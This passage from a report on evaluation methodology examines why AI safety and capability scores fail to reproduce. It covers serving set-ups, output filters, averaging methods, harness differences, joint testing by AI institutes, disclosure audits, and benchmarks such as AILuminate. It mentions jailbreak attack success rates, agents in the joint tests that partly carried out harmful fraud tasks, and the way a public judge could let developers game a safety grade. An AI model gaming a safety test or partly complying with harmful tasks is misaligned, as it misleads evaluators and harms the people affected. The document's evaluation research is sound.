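The same downloadable model can also give different answers depending on which company serves it. One provider may store the weights in 16 bits and another in 8. In the experiment by Beyer and colleagues, the attack success rate was 6 points lower with 8-bit weights than with 16-bit weights, though the gap could have been chance. Providers may also use different chat templates or handle settings differently. If a routing service picks the provider for each request, a single score can mix answers from several set-ups. Evaluators can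 avoid this by choosing one provider where the service allows it, and by saving the provider's name with each answer.

Filters outside the model can change a score even when the weights stay the same. Hong and colleagues distinguish filters that screen a prompt before it reaches the model from filters that check the answer before the user sees it. If a model carries out 20 of 100 harmful requests and a new filter blocks 15 of those answers, the attack success rate falls from 20% to 5%. The service is safer, but a company that uses the same model without the filter still faces the 20% rate. A harness should record blocked requests separately if the service identifies them, since a stock refusal from a filter can look just like one from the model.

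Hong and colleagues stress that an attack success rate depends on the whole configuration. For a hosted model, that includes the date. An evaluator who measures a rate of 12% can report it for the service, reached through a named provider in a particular week, but has not shown that the model has that rate in general.

Repeating the test within that week lets the evaluator recognise a later change. Suppose five runs on the same prompts average 12%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If nothing has changed, a single new run should fall within about 2.4 points of that average 95% of the time. A score of 18% six months later would be strong evidence of a change, but it wouldn't show whether the company had altered the weights, the hidden instructions or a filter. With only one original run, the evaluator would have no measure of ordinary variation against which to judge the new score.

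### Repeating the text or repeating the score

Exact repetition means getting the same text again, and statistical repetition means getting a score within the expected random variation of the first. Either can happen without the other. The 80 different answers about Feynman would probably all get the same label from a safety judge, while a harness with a padding error could produce the same wrong score every time.

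| Purpose | What has to repeat |
|---|---|
| Checking that a software change didn't affect the answers | The text |
| Finding the cause of one strange answer | The text |
| Claiming that a model carries out 5% of harmful requests | The score, within a stated margin |
| Claiming that one model is safer than another | The difference between their scores, within a stated margin |

Most safety claims are about rates, so testing them requires repeated sampling. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several answers per prompt where the budget allows, and reporting the average with error bars. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, the standard deviation of the AIME'24 score across six set-ups was 1.7 points with 16 answers per problem and 0.4 with 64. For a single greedy run, Yuan and colleagues recommend FP32.

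*Stochastic CHAOS* goes further and argues that deterministic inference should not be a goal, because the variation between answers is part of what evaluators should measure. This objection is weaker against seeded sampling, which can reproduce a range of answers.

Exact repetition is still useful when an evaluator runs the model locally. If a rerun on the same machine in deterministic mode gives different text, something in the configuration has changed, and the evaluator can start looking for the cause at the first token that differs. Without deterministic mode, the evaluator first has to rule out rounding differences.

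Neither kind of repetition is enough to establish that a model never does something. If a model refuses the same 500 prompts in every run, that shows only that it refuses those prompts under that configuration.

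## Attempts to reproduce reported numbers

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. The leaderboard and the paper had used different programs to run the test. MMLU is multiple-choice, so it should be one of the easier tests to score. Most safety tests have free-text answers, which leave more room for scores to differ between programs.

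### Three programs for MMLU

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs: the benchmark's original code, which Meta had adapted; the version in Stanford's HELM; and the one in lm-eval, which the leaderboard used. All three show the model five worked examples and then a question with four options. Their prompts differ only in details. For example, lm-eval leaves out the line that names the subject and adds the word "Choices" before the options.

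The scoring rules differ more. As in the earlier Mistral-7B example, the original code compares the probabilities of the letters A to D, while lm-eval at the time compared the probabilities of the full answers. HELM has the model generate its answer, so a model whose most likely next word isn't one of the letters gets no credit, even if it ranks the right letter above the other three.

| Model | Original code | HELM | lm-eval, January 2023 |
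|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

Falcon-40B trails LLaMA-65B by almost 8 points with the original code but leads it by 4 with lm-eval. No fixed correction could convert one implementation's scores into another's, because lm-eval's method lowered the strongest models' scores and raised Falcon-7B's from about chance to 35%.

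The original code and HELM agree to within 2.5 points on all eight models that Hugging Face tested, although their prompts differ slightly too. The scoring rule is therefore probably the main reason lm-eval's results differ, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. Contributors to lm-eval then changed its method to match the original code, and Hugging Face began rerunning every model on the leaderboard.

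Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which develops HELM, later compared developers' own MMLU scores with results from a common procedure. *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) used the same five examples per subject for every model and published all the raw prompts and predictions. Claude's prompt still differed from the one used for the other models.

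### One prompt style helps Mistral and hurts Falcon

Biderman and colleagues compared two common prompt styles on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions. The "cloze" prompt contains only the question, and the harness compares the probabilities the model assigns to the full answers. The MMLU-style prompt also lists lettered options, and the harness compares the probabilities of the letters.

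| Model | Cloze style | MMLU style |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |

Mistral-7B leads Falcon-7B by 10 points in the cloze style and by more than 46 in the MMLU style, where Falcon-7B scores close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options. Presumably Falcon-7B has the same knowledge of science in both styles but can't match letters to options.

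Biderman and colleagues also used these styles to work out how developers had produced their published scores. The MMLU style gave results consistent with the published ARC scores for Mixtral-8x7B and Llama 2 70B, while the other prompts they tried did not. They concluded that the developers had probably used the MMLU style without saying so. Trying likely settings until the score matches is reasonable when documentation is missing, but it can mislead because the effects of two wrong settings can cancel out.

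### Averages and rescaled scores

Two teams can agree on every verdict and still publish different totals. If category $k$ has $n_k$ prompts and $s_k$ successes, and there are $K$ categories, the two usual averages are

$$\text{micro} = \frac{\sum_k s_k}{\sum_k n_k}, \qquad \text{macro} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{s_k}{n_k}$$

The micro average gives every prompt the same weight, and the macro average gives every category the same weight. In this invented safety test, the smallest category has by far the highest rate of harmful answers:

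| Category | Prompts | Harmful answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| Hacking | 100 | 26 | 26% |
| Violence | 50 | 28 | 56% |
| **Micro average** | 300 | 84 | **28%** |
| **Macro average** | | | **34%** |

MMLU has 57 subjects of different sizes. Biderman and colleagues say that the micro average is correct for it, that the choice between micro and macro averages changes results by several percentage points, and that papers often don't report which one they used. Either average can make sense for a safety test. Designers often choose category sizes for convenience, which is an argument against the micro average. But the macro average depends heavily on small categories. In this example, one extra harmful answer about violence would raise the macro average by 0.67 points and the micro average by 0.33.

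Users of the Open LLM Leaderboard repeatedly ran into this kind of problem. In *MMLU reproducibility issue*, ykoreeda (2023) reported that the macro average of lm-eval's subject scores didn't match the leaderboard's figure. The maintainers replied that they processed lm-eval's results with their own code, which isn't fixed by specifying a version of lm-eval. In *Is it possible to share commit hash or link of lm-evaluation-harness repository*, another user, win7785, ran the exact commit of lm-eval that the maintainers had named and got 35.6% on MMLU for LLaMA-7B, but the leaderboard had shown 38.3%.

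The leaderboard's second version also rescaled its scores. As mo-arvan, in *Technical review of the latest changes in the OpenLLM leaderboard*, explains, the score expected from guessing becomes 0 and a perfect score becomes 100. In the forum thread *Can't reproduce Open LLM Leaderboard v2 normalized scores*, a user got 18.61 for Llama-2-7B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, while the leaderboard showed 9.57. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing gives about 10%, and

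$$100 \times \frac{18.61 - 10}{100 - 10} = 9.57$$

The user had therefore reproduced the result exactly and only needed to rescale it. The same user got 18.48 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, compared with 25.19 on the leaderboard. Rescaling can't explain that gap, because IFEval's lower bound is already zero.

### Safety tests rewritten for Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and outside contributors have rewritten many published tests for Inspect. To help readers compare a new score with the original paper's, the documentation would ideally show both scores for the same model and list the known differences. UK AISI's *StrongREJECT* describes the Inspect version of that benchmark in detail but gives no scores to compare with the paper's.

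The judge decides whether the model refused and rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. Let $r$ be 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ and $v$ be the two ratings. The answer's score is

$$\frac{(1-r)(s+v)}{2}$$

A refusal therefore scores 0, and the highest possible score is 5. Dividing by 5 doesn't necessarily make the result comparable with a score from 0 to 1. Suppose a model doesn't refuse but gives a useless answer that gets the lowest rating on both scales. The answer scores 1 out of 5, or 0.2. If a program first converted each rating to a scale from 0 to 1, the same answer would score 0.

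The Inspect version also skips an answer when the judge's output lacks a rating or has the wrong format. This has little effect on the results if such failures are rare and random, but it makes the tested model look safer if the judge sometimes declines to grade the most harmful answers.

Its change log records two updates in February 2026. The first fixed how the software chooses a judge when the user sets none. The second, four days later, changed the version number from 1.0.1 to 2-A to fit a new numbering scheme. Only the first could have affected scores, but a reader going by the version numbers alone might think that it was minor and that the second changed the test.

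Some other reimplemented benchmarks come with more information for comparison, though they measure capabilities rather than safety. UK AISI's *PaperBench* describes a benchmark in which AI agents try to replicate research papers, and lists the Inspect version's differences from the original. For example, the original reruns the agent's code in a fresh container, while the Inspect version uses the container the agent worked in. Code that depends on a file or package left over from the agent's work could therefore pass in Inspect but fail in the original.

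RExBench tests whether agents can extend existing research code. The UK AI Security Institute's catalogue reports a comparison in which the same agent and model ran three times in the original software and three times in the adapted version. Both versions had a 100% success rate on one task. On the other, the adapted version scored 100% and the original 66.67%, a difference of one failed run. With three runs each, even three successes against none would give only $p = 0.1$ in a standard exact test. A comparison this small can reveal an adaptation that doesn't work at all, but it can't show that two versions give the same scores.

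### Three institutes and one model

The international network that recommends Inspect and Moonshot to outside evaluators used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members have held several joint exercises to find out why their results differ. In the first, in October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes all tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. They used public capability tests, since the aim was to compare methods.

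*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that three institutes tested the same model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and got scores that differed by more than 5 points. All three gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the difference to different token limits and different code for extracting the final answer from the text.

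| Institute | GSM8K before the fix | GSM8K after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| United States | | 96.4% ± 0.5 |
| United Kingdom | | 94.8% ± 0.6 |

The UK score remained 1.6 points below the US one. If the margins are standard errors, which fits the size of the test, the gap is about twice its standard error and could only just be due to chance. Different worked examples may also have contributed, since the US and Singapore used the same eight and the UK apparently didn't.

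On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately wrote their own prompts. The UK institute gave basic instructions with no examples and got 73.3. Singapore's added four examples and got 77.5. The US institute asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent longer on detailed instructions and got 82.7. The scores differ because each institute measured a different configuration, not because of bugs, and the network suggests reporting the whole range of results. It also discussed having teams settle such choices in a plan registered before testing begins.

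A second exercise covered two open-weight models in ten languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reports in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* that its members created 6,000 translated prompts for the exercise, partly to see whether a model answers the same question differently in another language.

### Agent tests and shared errors

The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. The European Commission announced its part in *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one on cybersecurity and one on fraud and leaks of private information.

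In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two openly released models, called E and F, on Cybench and InterCode. Both benchmarks consist of hacking puzzles in which the model must find a hidden text string. The three teams agreed on a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt and the same tools. Each team then varied some of these settings.

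The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect on success rates. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference. According to the results section, higher temperatures reduced Model E's success rate but not Model F's. The key findings at the end swap the two models, presumably by mistake.

Even at the same temperature, the two models' sampling settings also differed. The software excluded the least likely tokens before each draw for Model F but not for Model E. Seah and colleagues think this may be why temperature affected Model F less. Two teams could both report "temperature 1.0" and still sample from different sets of tokens.

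The main statistical model has terms for the benchmark, task, AI model and settings, but not for the institute. It therefore helps explain which settings matter, but doesn't measure how closely the three institutes agree when they use the same settings.

Using the same test materials can also repeat their errors. The instructions for one InterCode task called a file `encrypt.txt` when it was actually named `encrypt.py`, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Models E and F both failed another task on all ten attempts. In at least one of those attempts, the agent couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of such environment problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's, although a more capable agent might have worked around some of them. Every institute that used the same files and environment could get the same wrong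 score, so finding these errors required reading the transcripts, not just comparing scores.

The fraud and privacy strand is closer to an ordinary safety test, but it isn't a replication by several teams, because Singapore ran nearly all the tests, 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The other institutes labelled the saved transcripts in their own languages. Many tasks came from existing benchmarks, including four from HarmBench, with changes such as turning "write instructions to do this" into "do this", so the pass rates can't be compared with the original benchmarks' published scores.

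Even with one run and one set of answers, the totals didn't always match. Canada's chapter gives Model A's pass rate in English as 57.1%, and France's as 60%. The first figure fits 89 passes out of 156 tasks. If the French team had excluded eight tasks that annotators marked as impossible to assess, the same 89 passes would give 60.1%. This is only a guess, and the difference could also have arisen if some labels were revised between the two chapters.

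The labels were also less settled than in a chat test. One judge model disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other disagreed on 23% to 41%. Sometimes an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. The annotators counted this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, while some judges counted it as a pass because the agent hadn't finished.

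### Diagnosing a mismatch

The network has since published its first guidance on good practice. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance addresses comparability in both how evaluators generate answers and how they analyse them. The same division is useful for finding out why a score doesn't reproduce.

Changing one setting at a time makes a reproduction easier to interpret. Chouldechova and colleagues changed several at once when they reran a published jailbreak baseline, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the higher score.

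Suppose a paper reports an attack success rate of 34%, and a second team runs the same benchmark on the same downloaded model and gets 12%. The paper's result is from the averaging example above, with 84 harmful answers to 300 requests. The second team corrects the differences in order, keeping each correction in place.

| Correction | Harmful answers | Score | New answers needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
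| None (first attempt) | 48 of 400 | 12% | |
| Same prompts | 45 of 300 | 15% | No |
| Same text sent to the model | 60 of 300 | 20% | Yes |
| Same decoding and token limit | 75 of 300 | 25% | Yes |
| Same judge | 84 of 300 | 28% | No |
| Same averaging method | 84 of 300 | 34% | No |

The team starts by counting the prompts, which takes a minute. Its harness loaded 400, but the paper used only the 300 that don't involve copyright. Small differences are also clues. The UK AI Security Institute's catalogue lists 39 of Cybench's 40 tasks and 78 InterCode tasks, whereas the joint exercise used 79 InterCode tasks. Even if the counts match, the team should compare the prompts themselves, since two versions of a dataset can be the same size.

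Next, the team prints the complete text the model received, including the system prompt and the template's markers. The harness had added a default system prompt that the paper didn't use. The team checks the text before the decoding settings because a change in the text can change every answer, and it would have to repeat any later comparison.

The third check covers temperature, other sampling settings, the number of tries and the token limit. Here, the team had used a limit of 150 tokens per answer, while the paper's limit was 512. The harness version can also matter. UK AISI's change log for Inspect lists recent fixes that affect what happens when some agents reach a limit. In one case, reaching the limit now ends only that agent instead of the whole test item.

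The team then switches to the paper's judge, with the same instructions and cutoff, and finally to the macro average. At this last stage it should also check whether either team rescaled the scores or left answers out of the total.

The size of each step depends on the order in which the changes were made. For example, a longer token limit adds more to the score if the judge can already recognise harmful content near the end of an answer. The table therefore shows how the team got from 12% to 34%, but it doesn't prove that a longer token limit adds 5 points in general.

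Reproduced scores rarely match the reported ones exactly. If the model's answers are sampled, the team reproducing a score can stop looking for causes once the remaining gap is no larger than the variation between its own repeated runs. It should also compare verdicts on each prompt where the original team published them, because two runs can have the same total score but different verdicts on individual prompts.

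### Rescoring saved answers

Before generating anything new, the team can find out whether to suspect the judge or the answers. Suppose it has just corrected the list of prompts, and the original team has published its answers. It runs both judges on both sets and calculates the micro average each time:

| | Original judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 28% | 25% |
| New answers | 17% | 15% |

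Each row contains the same answers, so any difference within it comes from the judges. Differences within a column come from the answers, since the judge is the same, as long as its verdicts are repeatable. Changing the answers accounts for 10 or 11 of the 13 points between 28% and 15%, and changing the judge accounts for the other 2 or 3, so the team should look first at the prompt text and the decoding settings.

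In symbols, let $S(a, j)$ be the score that judge $j$ gives to answers $a$, with $o$ for the original team and $n$ for the new one. Then

$$S(o,o) - S(n,n) = \underbrace{[S(o,o) - S(n,o)]}_{\text{answers: } 28 - 17 = 11} + \underbrace{[S(n,o) - S(n,n)]}_{\text{judge: } 17 - 15 = 2}$$

Swapping the judge and the answers in the opposite order, through the other corner of the table, attributes 3 points to the judge and 10 to the answers. The two splits differ because the judges disagree more often on the original answers. If the splits differed a lot, the team would want to read the disputed answers before attributing the gap to either cause.

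This version of the calculation doesn't need the original answers. $S(o,o)$ is the published score, converted to the same kind of average if necessary, and the team can get $S(n,o)$ by scoring its own answers with the original judge. The method therefore works for many papers that name their judge but don't release their data.

Saved answers can also show the effect of a lower token limit. Seah and colleagues took agent runs with limits of 2.5 and 5 million tokens and counted how many successes had used no more than 10,000 tokens, 100,000 tokens and so on. Success rates had almost stopped rising before 1 million. Doubling the limit from 2.5 to 5 million tokens barely helped Model E, even though it had hit the lower limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts.

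For a chat test, the team can cut its 512-token answers to 150 tokens and send them to the judge again. If the original team saved only 150-token answers, getting longer ones requires running the model again, which is impossible if it was a hosted model that the company has since withdrawn.

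## What evaluation reports disclose

A team trying to reproduce a score can match the original settings only if somebody published them. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 100,000 public results for 5,816 models and checked whether each one came with a temperature and a token limit. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one required setting. For tests of agents, the requirements included the evaluation plan and its limits, which were always missing.

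### How often settings are missing

Much of the data came from a shared collection of more than 200,000 results from sources in 31 formats. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection and reports the share of results that include each piece of information, averaged so that every format has equal weight. The table shows some of these averages next to shares of all results.

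| Information | Share of all results | Average across the 31 formats |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | – | 100% |
| Metric | – | 77% |
| Number of samples | – | 30% |
| Service that ran the model | 2% | 27% |
| Temperature | 6.1% | 23% |
| Token limit | 4.4% | 23% |

The temperature and token-limit figures in the middle column come from Reuel and colleagues, and the rest of the table comes from Batzner and colleagues. The two columns probably differ so much because a few very large sources give almost no settings. A researcher who runs a model locally has no service to name, so a missing service isn't always an omission.

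The 96.5% probably overstates how often researchers failed to report a setting. If a paper gives the temperature in an appendix and a leaderboard copies only the score, the setting can be missing from the collection. But the check doesn't require the system prompt, judge, random seed or hardware, so a result can pass and still be impossible to repeat. Both audits cover all kinds of benchmarks, and safety tests may differ from the average. On judges, Wan and colleagues found in their review that 23 of 76 red-teaming papers gave no definition of harm.

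Developers disclosed fewer of their evaluation settings than independent evaluators did. Reuel and colleagues had results from both for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. On average, the developers' entries included 0.0% of the basic settings, while the independent evaluators' entries included 16.6%. This may be partly because developers often publish scores in announcements and PDF reports, whereas independent evaluators more often share harness logs.

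Most scores also can't be checked against another party's, because 98.2% of model–benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Of 181 groups of scores from more than one organisation, 94 showed a gap above the 5% threshold that Reuel and colleagues set. The threshold ignores sampling error, so some of these gaps may be due to chance. Safety tests relied less on developers, who were the only source of 0.8% of the results, compared with 15.1% for agent tests.

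### Undocumented subsets

Researchers often run only part of a benchmark. Beyer and colleagues found published evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, and many of the papers explained the selection poorly or not at all. Xhonneux, first author of the paper with 40 prompts, and Geisler, first author of one with 100, are also Beyer's co-authors.

The selection can matter more than the size. Suppose a model carries out 80 of the 400 requests in an invented benchmark, or 20%, and a paper reports its score on 50 of them:

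| How the researchers chose the 50 prompts | Score |
|---|---|
| At random | Usually between 10% and 30% |
| The first 50 in the file, which are all about fraud | 36% |
| Only prompts that the model refused in a trial run | 0% |

If the paper reports 36% without explaining its choice of 50 prompts, a second team that gets 20% on the full benchmark can't tell whether its set-up is wrong. If the paper lists the prompts' identifiers, the team can find its saved answers to those 50 and recalculate the score in minutes. It can also compare the two models prompt by prompt, which is impossible if the subset is undocumented. Beyer and colleagues also warn that prompts used to train a defence may appear in the test and make the defence look better than it is.

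A report can also name a benchmark without disclosing that the score comes from only a subset of it. Reuel and colleagues traced a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" to MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from the full set.

Testing on a subset of prompts saves a lot of computation. With its default settings, GCG needs 256,000 forward passes (runs of the model) per prompt, or about 102 million for 400 prompts and 13 million for 50. But if each paper uses its own subset, later researchers have to rerun every earlier method on their own subset to make a fair comparison. Beyer and colleagues think this uses more computation in total across the field.

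They propose that new benchmarks come with a small, fixed development split for quick experiments, with the full set still required for main claims. They acknowledge the risk that reviewers will start accepting development scores as final results, but even then everyone would at least be using the same small set.

### What developers put in system cards

AI companies usually publish a system card, also called a model card or model report, with a major new model. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three of these reports from spring 2025 against a reporting checklist. Their paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, covers tests of whether a model has knowledge useful for chemical or biological weapons.

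Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met somewhere in the three reports, and eight were fully met. The reports met fewer criteria for any single test. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. For their best-documented tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report at least partly met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report at least partly met 5 of 19.

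None of the companies fully described how it had elicited the model's answers, gave an example question, or specified what result would have changed its conclusion. For versions of the same virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals.

The virology test also shows how the choice of format can hide a difference between models. OpenAI used a version with one correct option per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires selecting every correct option, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had disclosed that it used the single-answer version, but readers had no warning that this version might be too easy to separate the models, although SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method.

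The number of tries can vary between one company's tests. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) describes a developer that reported results from 12 tries on hacking puzzles, often one try on self-improvement tests, and the consensus of 32 answers on multiple-choice biology questions. Each choice may suit its test, but the resulting percentages measure different things.

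Reed and colleagues chose companies that were among the most open, so a typical developer probably disclosed less. They excluded red teaming, and their figures don't show how well companies document refusal tests. The three reports are well over a year old, and practice may have changed since.

### STREAM

The checklist in that audit is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria ask for much of what a reproduction needs:

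- the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test and the way the evaluators elicited answers
- the number of questions and the scoring method
- for an automated judge, the underlying model, any changes to it, and whether anyone compared it with human graders or other automated ones
- the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other test conditions

A model tested with its safeguards on can look less dangerous than it would be if someone found a way around them, so some developers also test a "helpful-only" version without the safety measures. Readers can't interpret a score without knowing which version produced it.

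STREAM's first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, though its authors think it would be easy to extend. It assesses only the reporting, so a poor test with good documentation would pass. The audit's three authors also helped write STREAM. The reports they assessed came out before STREAM did, so the audit shows how much a developer would need to change to comply, but it can't show whether any has adopted the standard.

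*EvalCards* (2025) proposes a more general format for reporting evaluations. Developers would state which languages they tested and whether a result involved images or only text, publish the prompts, and report safety results separately.

### A shared file format

Every Eval Ever addresses the more basic problem that harnesses and leaderboards save results in incompatible formats. A record in its format describes who ran the test, which model they used and how they accessed it, the generation settings, and the scores. It can also link to a file with every prompt and answer. Software automatically converts logs from HELM, lm-eval and Inspect into this format, so evaluators don't have to fill in another form.

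Few of the fields are required. A result without a temperature is still valid, and the record shows that the setting is missing. This lets the collection include old results that a stricter standard would reject, but using the format doesn't guarantee better disclosure. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that laboratories and leaderboards may keep omitting settings.

They tested the format by rerunning three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and comparing the scores with the official ones, prompt by prompt. On one benchmark, the two runs had used different examples because the data software had changed the order of the rows. On another, the official answers from Pythia models were empty and scored zero, while the new answers contained text and scored slightly higher. Average scores alone would have shown little sign of either fault. The shared records revealed these differences, but can't always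 show what caused them, because the original logs may lack details of how the model was served.

### AILuminate and ModelBench

The industry group MLCommons takes a more centralised approach with AILuminate, a safety benchmark covering 12 hazard categories. MLCommons controls the test prompts, the judge and the use of its name. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of 12,000 prompts, one for practice and one kept secret for official grades. The harness, ModelBench, is open source.

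The score is the percentage of answers that break the benchmark's rules. A score of 0.1% or less earns the top grade, Excellent. The other grades depend on a ratio,

$$S^* = \frac{S_{\text{system}}}{S_{\text{reference}}}$$

where the reference comes from the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. MLCommons uses the worse of those two scores. A ratio of 0.5 or less is Very Good, and one between 0.5 and 1.5 is Good.

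Companies that advertise a grade must state the benchmark version. They must also keep the same system prompt, weights and safety features as in the test, or present the system as untested. They don't have to publish the prompt.

MLCommons also keeps the judge secret. The judge combines the verdicts of several models, and Ghosh and colleagues disclose neither the models nor the method of combining them. If they did, a developer could use the judge to block every answer it would flag and get a perfect score even if the system were not perfectly safe.

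This is a reasonable precaution, but it makes the grades harder to check. The designers tuned the judge to miss few harmful answers, at the cost of more false alarms, and they consider its errors the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. They argue that the effect on grades is much smaller because the reference models face the same judge. Invented numbers show that a grade can still change:

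| | True rate of harmful answers | Rate if the judge also flags 1% of harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| Reference | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Ratio | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Grade | Very Good | Good |

The false alarms add about the same amount to both scores, which pushes the ratio towards 1. With 12,000 prompts, the sampling error on a rate of 1% is only about 0.1 percentage points, so more prompts would do little to fix this bias. Ghosh and colleagues warn that the error band can span several grades.

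AILuminate has been more visibly adopted than the other proposals. The first published results included systems from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the grades to describe frontier models. Version 1.0 does not cover social bias, long conversations or expert attackers. According to MLCommons, the benchmarks now cover safety in English, French and Chinese, and a separate benchmark tests jailbreaks in English.

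Sources differ on how much of the practice set is public. Ghosh and colleagues say that 10% of it, or 1,200 prompts, is public and the rest is available on request. The MLCommons website describes all 12,000 practice prompts as public.

### NIST's draft guidance

In the United States, NIST took comments on its draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary, so it does not require developers to disclose anything.

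NIST's draft focuses on what models can do, although it notes that many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness. A Princeton University group welcomed this note in its comments and asked NIST to widen the scope. In guidance published in July, the international network of AI institutes already refers evaluators to the draft for advice on testing agents (NAAIMES, 2026). Both documents therefore offer the least help with refusal tests.

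### Reasons for withholding details

Cost is a good reason not to run a full benchmark or pay people to check thousands of answers. McCaslin and colleagues also note that companies write their reports under commercial time pressure. But time pressure hardly justifies leaving out a temperature or token limit that is already in the harness's configuration.

Small teams can disclose their evaluations in detail. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) released the code, fixed configurations, scenarios and raw results for SimpleAudit, a tool that compares the safety of models where no labelled benchmark exists. An auditor model questions the model under test, and another model judges the conversation. They treat any change to the scenarios, auditor, judge or sampling settings as a new measuring instrument, whose scores can't be compared directly with the old ones.

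Their results support such a strict rule. In an analysis of variance on eight Norwegian scenarios, the model under test had the largest effect on the score (partial $\eta^2$ of 0.52), but the auditor (0.28) and judge (0.25) also mattered. A single run on a safety-trained model typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. For the average of nine runs, the gap was 0.9 points, partly because those runs were also in the ten-run average.

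Hazardous content is a stronger reason for secrecy, since both a weapons test and a model's answers to it may contain dangerous information. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave out such details, show them to an independent body such as an AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the report. For refusal tests, evaluators could also publish each prompt's identifier and verdict without the text, which would allow paired comparisons between models without revealing how to build a weapon. Dangerous prompts don't justify withholding the decoding settings.

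Publishing test prompts also lets them leak into training data, which can make a model look safer than it is. Beyer and colleagues suggest releasing new test sets regularly, for example every quarter. Alternatively, a third party can keep the test private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme that scores models on hidden data, beginning with models that handle images and text. AILuminate combines a private test with an online practice test, which serves as a form of development split. MLCommons' *Technical Users* says the practice test uses the private judge and about half the prompts. Developers can use its results internally but can't publish them under the MLCommons name, which reduces the temptation to treat a practice score as final.

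Keeping prompts private prevents outsiders from checking them. Chouldechova and colleagues found harmless requests in a set of supposedly harmful prompts only because they could read the set. A public sample helps if it is drawn at random from the same pool as the private prompts.

Keeping prompts private is also difficult when the model belongs to a company. Either the evaluator sends the prompts to the company's servers, where the company could read them, or the company gives the evaluator the model's weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way to avoid both, which Google announced in August with MLCommons, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and others. A Gemini Flash Lite model and the confidential test run together in a sealed computing environment, where Google can't see the prompts and the evaluator can't see the weights.

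The environment is part of Google's own cloud service, so the evaluators depend on its cryptographic checks to show that it works as described. It is also a pilot with one small model. If the method works more widely, companies will find it harder to refuse outside tests on the grounds that their weights are secret. Readers will still need to know the system prompt, token limit and judge, which the sealed environment doesn't disclose by itself.
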